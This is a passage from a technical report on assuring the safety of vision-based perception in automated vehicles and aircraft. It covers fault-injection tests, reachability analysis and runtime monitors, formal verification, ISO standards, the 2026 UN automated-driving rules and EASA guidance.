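The effects of individual errors differed widely from these averages. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. In 0.58 seconds, a crossing car at its top speed of 54 kilometres an hour travels 8.7 metres. Rotating the cars' positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. When the error concerned the third car in the row, collisions were less common than with no error. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout and timing of their junction, so the ranking could easily change at another junction.

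The odds also understate how dangerous an error is once it occurs. In about half of the runs with injection switched on, the program decided once, at the start, whether the error would appear. The probability that it would appear was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so about 82% of these runs contained no error.

This makes another result hard to explain. The smallest distance between the self-driving car and the other cars averaged 8.62 metres without injection and was 1.73 metres shorter in the runs with a single draw at the start. If the 82% of those runs without an error matched the baseline, the distance in the remaining runs would have had to shrink by an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the baseline average itself. Something other than the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results do not have this problem, because errors with a probability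 of 1% or 5% left the odds of a collision about the same.

A carmaker could use tests like these to estimate the chance that a miss causes harm, then combine that estimate with sensor-level tests of how often dirt or fog makes its detector miss a car. Both sets of tests have to cover the same kind of miss, because a simulation that removes one car for a single frame is little guide to the effect of mud that hides the same part of the road for an hour. Nascimento and colleagues also used a simple control program with no fallback, and a more cautious program might wait when a car suddenly vanished.

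### The taxiing aircraft

A perception score cannot replace tests of safety requirements, because the effect of an error depends on where the vehicle is and what it does next. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) demonstrated this with a simulated light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. A neural network used images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline, and a simple controller used those estimates to steer it back towards the line.

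Suppose the network always places the aircraft 3 metres too far to the right. The controller steers until the estimated offset is zero, which leaves the aircraft 3 metres to the left of the centreline. This is harmless on a runway that extends 10 metres to each side. But a much smaller error can take the aircraft off the runway if it is already near the edge and pointing outwards.

To find the dangerous cases, Chakraborty and colleagues used reachability analysis, which works out the starting positions from which a vehicle will end up somewhere unsafe. For this runway, let l be the distance to the nearest edge, with a negative sign outside it:

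l = 10 − |p|

where p is the distance from the centreline. The value of a starting state x is the smallest l on the path that follows:

V(x) = min over time of l(x(t))

An aircraft that starts 4 metres from the line has l = 6. If the network's errors later take it 11 metres from the line, l falls to −1, so V = −1 and the starting state is unsafe.

Simulating a path from each of a million starting states would have taken about 70 days. Chakraborty and colleagues instead collected one image and one steering command for each state and trained a second network to estimate V, which took about 15 hours. The estimate is good for finding failures, but it does not prove that the remaining states are safe, because the second network can be wrong too.

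Poorer image quality did not always lead to worse results. In one morning scene, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this mistake, and the aircraft stayed on. From other positions, darkness hid the centreline and caused the failure. The researchers also labelled images by the size of the network's error, but the controller corrected some large errors, and some small ones led the aircraft off the runway. An ensemble of five networks gave no better warning of failure because the networks sometimes produced the same wrong answer.

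They then trained a monitor to recognise images from unsafe states and set its threshold with conformal prediction. This method uses labelled images to choose a threshold that catches the desired share of the unsafe ones, here 99.5%. The same share then holds on average for new unsafe images, provided they come from the same distribution. The monitor caught an average of 99.2% of unsafe images on five runways in evening light, which was not in the training data. It caught only 98.1% in clear weather at Newark, a runway it had not been trained on. At San Francisco, also a new runway, it caught 99.9% but classified just 70% to 72% of all images correctly, so it raised many false alarms.

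With the monitor and a fallback that slowed the aircraft after each alarm, the share of unsafe starting states fell by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%, so most of the unsafe states remained. Each alarm reduced the speed by only 0.01 metres a second. At 25 images a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, which may be one reason the fallback did not help more. The percentages also weight every state equally, although an aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline, so they are not failure rates for real taxiing.

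### What formal verification can prove

Tests can only sample the possible inputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For example, it can show that a network still detects a particular car after any brightness change of up to 10%.

One common method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a change in brightness b lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and two signals in a small network are

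h₁ = max(0, 0.6 + b) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 + b)

The network reports a car if the score 3h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5. The signals h₁ and h₂ lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and between 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. These ranges allow a score as low as 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the proof fails.

But h₁ and h₂ cannot take those two values together, because the same b changes both. Keeping track of this gives a score of 3 × (0.6 + b) − 2 × (0.5 + b) = 0.8 + b, which is never below 0.7. This proves that the network detects the car. A proof can therefore fail because the method is too coarse, even when the network is safe. More careful methods take much more computation, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that verification often works only for small networks with certain kinds of calculation in their layers.

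Blur can have a similar description that uses one number, s. As s runs from 0 to 1, the images (1 − s) · x + s · blur(x) cover every mixture of a sharp image x and a blurred copy. A black patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible positions on an image of 100 by 100, so a computer can test each one. If every pixel of the patch can have any value, there are far too many combinations to test, and the proof needs ranges or a design such as the strip-voting classifier described earlier.

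The proof covers the stated formula and the images to which engineers apply it. It does not show that real fog follows the formula, or that the network will detect a different car on another street. A proof also cannot help if a patch completely hides a distant pedestrian, because the images with and without the pedestrian can be identical. Engineers could then try to prove that the monitor always raises an alarm for a patch of that size.

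A proof about the network also does not establish what the vehicle will do, as the taxiing aircraft shows. Proofs are most useful for small components with few inputs, such as the rule that lowers a car's speed when its detection range falls.

### What the ISO standards ask for

The international standards specify what kinds of evidence manufacturers should produce, but they give little guidance on getting from an injury rate to a miss rate. The table follows the account by Werling and colleagues, who had to apply all three standards.

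| Standard | Evidence it asks for | Problem with degraded data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | An analysis of hazards from malfunctions, safety requirements with an integrity level, and tests showing that hardware and software meet them | It expects engineers to fix every error they find, but perception always has some |
| ISO 21448 | Scenarios that expose performance limits, a criterion for acceptable risk, and monitoring after release | It is vague about how to turn the criterion for the vehicle into one for a component |
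| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence about the data, training and tools behind a learned component | It assumes that the component already has a target |

The integrity level in ISO 26262 depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The strictest level, D, requires the most thorough development and testing. The driver's ability to intervene makes a large difference. A lane-keeping assistant can limit its steering force so that the driver can always overpower it, and this limit works without a camera. If the driver is not watching the road, no such simple safeguard can compensate for the system's failure to detect a pedestrian.

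Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians up to 50 metres away with an error of at most 1 metre. The software will always fail in some test cases, so nobody can meet this requirement with certainty. BMW's framework therefore uses measured failure probabilities and simulations. Outsiders cannot check whether the real system met its target, because the methods are BMW's own and Werling and colleagues chose their published numbers for clarity rather than realism.

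### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can carry over into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before it is sold. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

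Both texts centre on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a dirty camera, the claim might be that soiling causes fewer than 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour. The argument would be the multiplication at the start of this section, and the evidence would be the measured rate of soiling, the monitor's misses and the fault-injection results.

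The manufacturer has to choose and defend that number because the draft sets no numerical performance limits. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, lists a minimum detection range for each speed. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that the new rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits degraded data in one respect, since passing a fixed test in one kind of fog would be little evidence that a system can handle mud or a late frame. But manufacturers could define a dangerous episode differently, and their miss rates would then not be comparable.

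The rules limit this freedom. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management, that test environments, including simulations, must meet strict credibility criteria, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A carmaker that tests its monitor in simulated fog would therefore need to show how closely the simulation matches real fog.

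In comments to NHTSA, the US car industry's main association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objects that nobody has defined a measurable "competent and careful" driver. It also criticises the draft's rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions, because an absolute ban ignores limits such as obscured sensors. The objection about measurement is strong, but the one about sensors is weaker, since a car can slow down when a sensor is obscured, and a carmaker who knows that mud can blind a camera can plan for it. The association proposes judging such cases by whether the risk is unreasonable, which would again mean looking at rates like those above.

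#### Failures and fallback

The regulation requires a response to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation in which these words share one meaning, which is any failure in the system's ability to drive within its ODD. This would include warnings from other vehicle systems, faults that a human driver would notice without a warning, and faults in the automated system itself. If this explanation is adopted, a carmaker could hardly argue that mud on a lens falls outside the rule because no part has broken. Fog too dense for the ODD would come under the rules for leaving the ODD.

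AUTOCRYPT's summary distinguishes features that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. If that person is absent or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on one proposal, notes that the experts had not fully explored how fallbacks would differ between the two kinds of feature, and recommends leaving out an explanation for now.

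Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails. But the engineering organisation SAE, in a proposal listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), points out that this requirement does not cover vehicles that reach the condition in an unsafe place or come into conflict with other traffic on the way. A robotaxi that stopped in a live lane in fog might therefore count as a success. A manufacturer that wants to know how often its fallbacks fail would still have to count such stops.

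#### Monitoring in service

Once vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. A data recorder must store information about the automated system's performance. Manufacturers can use these data to correct the assumptions in a safety case. If a fleet encounters one dangerous episode every 20 hours instead of the assumed one every 100, the residual hazard rate is five times the calculated value.

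The share of missed episodes is much harder to monitor, because a car that misses fog does not record the miss. Crash reports reveal only the misses that caused harm, and if each miss had a 1% chance of causing harm, there would be about 99 harmless misses for each harmful one. Engineers could look for misses by comparing the cars' visibility estimates with data from weather stations, data from nearby cars, or recordings that people check afterwards. A random sample of drives in which the monitor gave no alert would be especially useful, since it does not depend on anything having gone wrong.

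Reporting thresholds may also matter for sensors. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that a rule based on whether a vehicle had to be towed could include minor collisions, because slight sensor damage can leave an automated car unable to drive. Such reports might still help engineers learn how often knocks disable or misalign sensors. A guidance document is supposed to settle such questions, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest it could be adopted.

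### European guidance for aircraft

EASA, the European aviation regulator, is more specific about monitors than the UN rules. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks developers to build systems that check whether their inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and whether their outputs are within specified limits for performance and confidence. The system has to indicate when inputs or outputs fail these checks. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on turning its approach into more detailed specifications.

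Requiring both checks makes sense for degraded images because a blurred image can pass every range check and still be unlike the training images. Developers also have to record data during operation and keep assessing safety, much as the UN rules require for cars.

Installing monitors does not show that they work well enough. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues built cover most of what EASA asks for, yet 17.7% of the images that all three accepted led to errors. During an approach at 25 images a second, that would mean more than four errors a second if spread evenly, so the aircraft would need tracking software or another instrument to catch the errors before they reached the controls.
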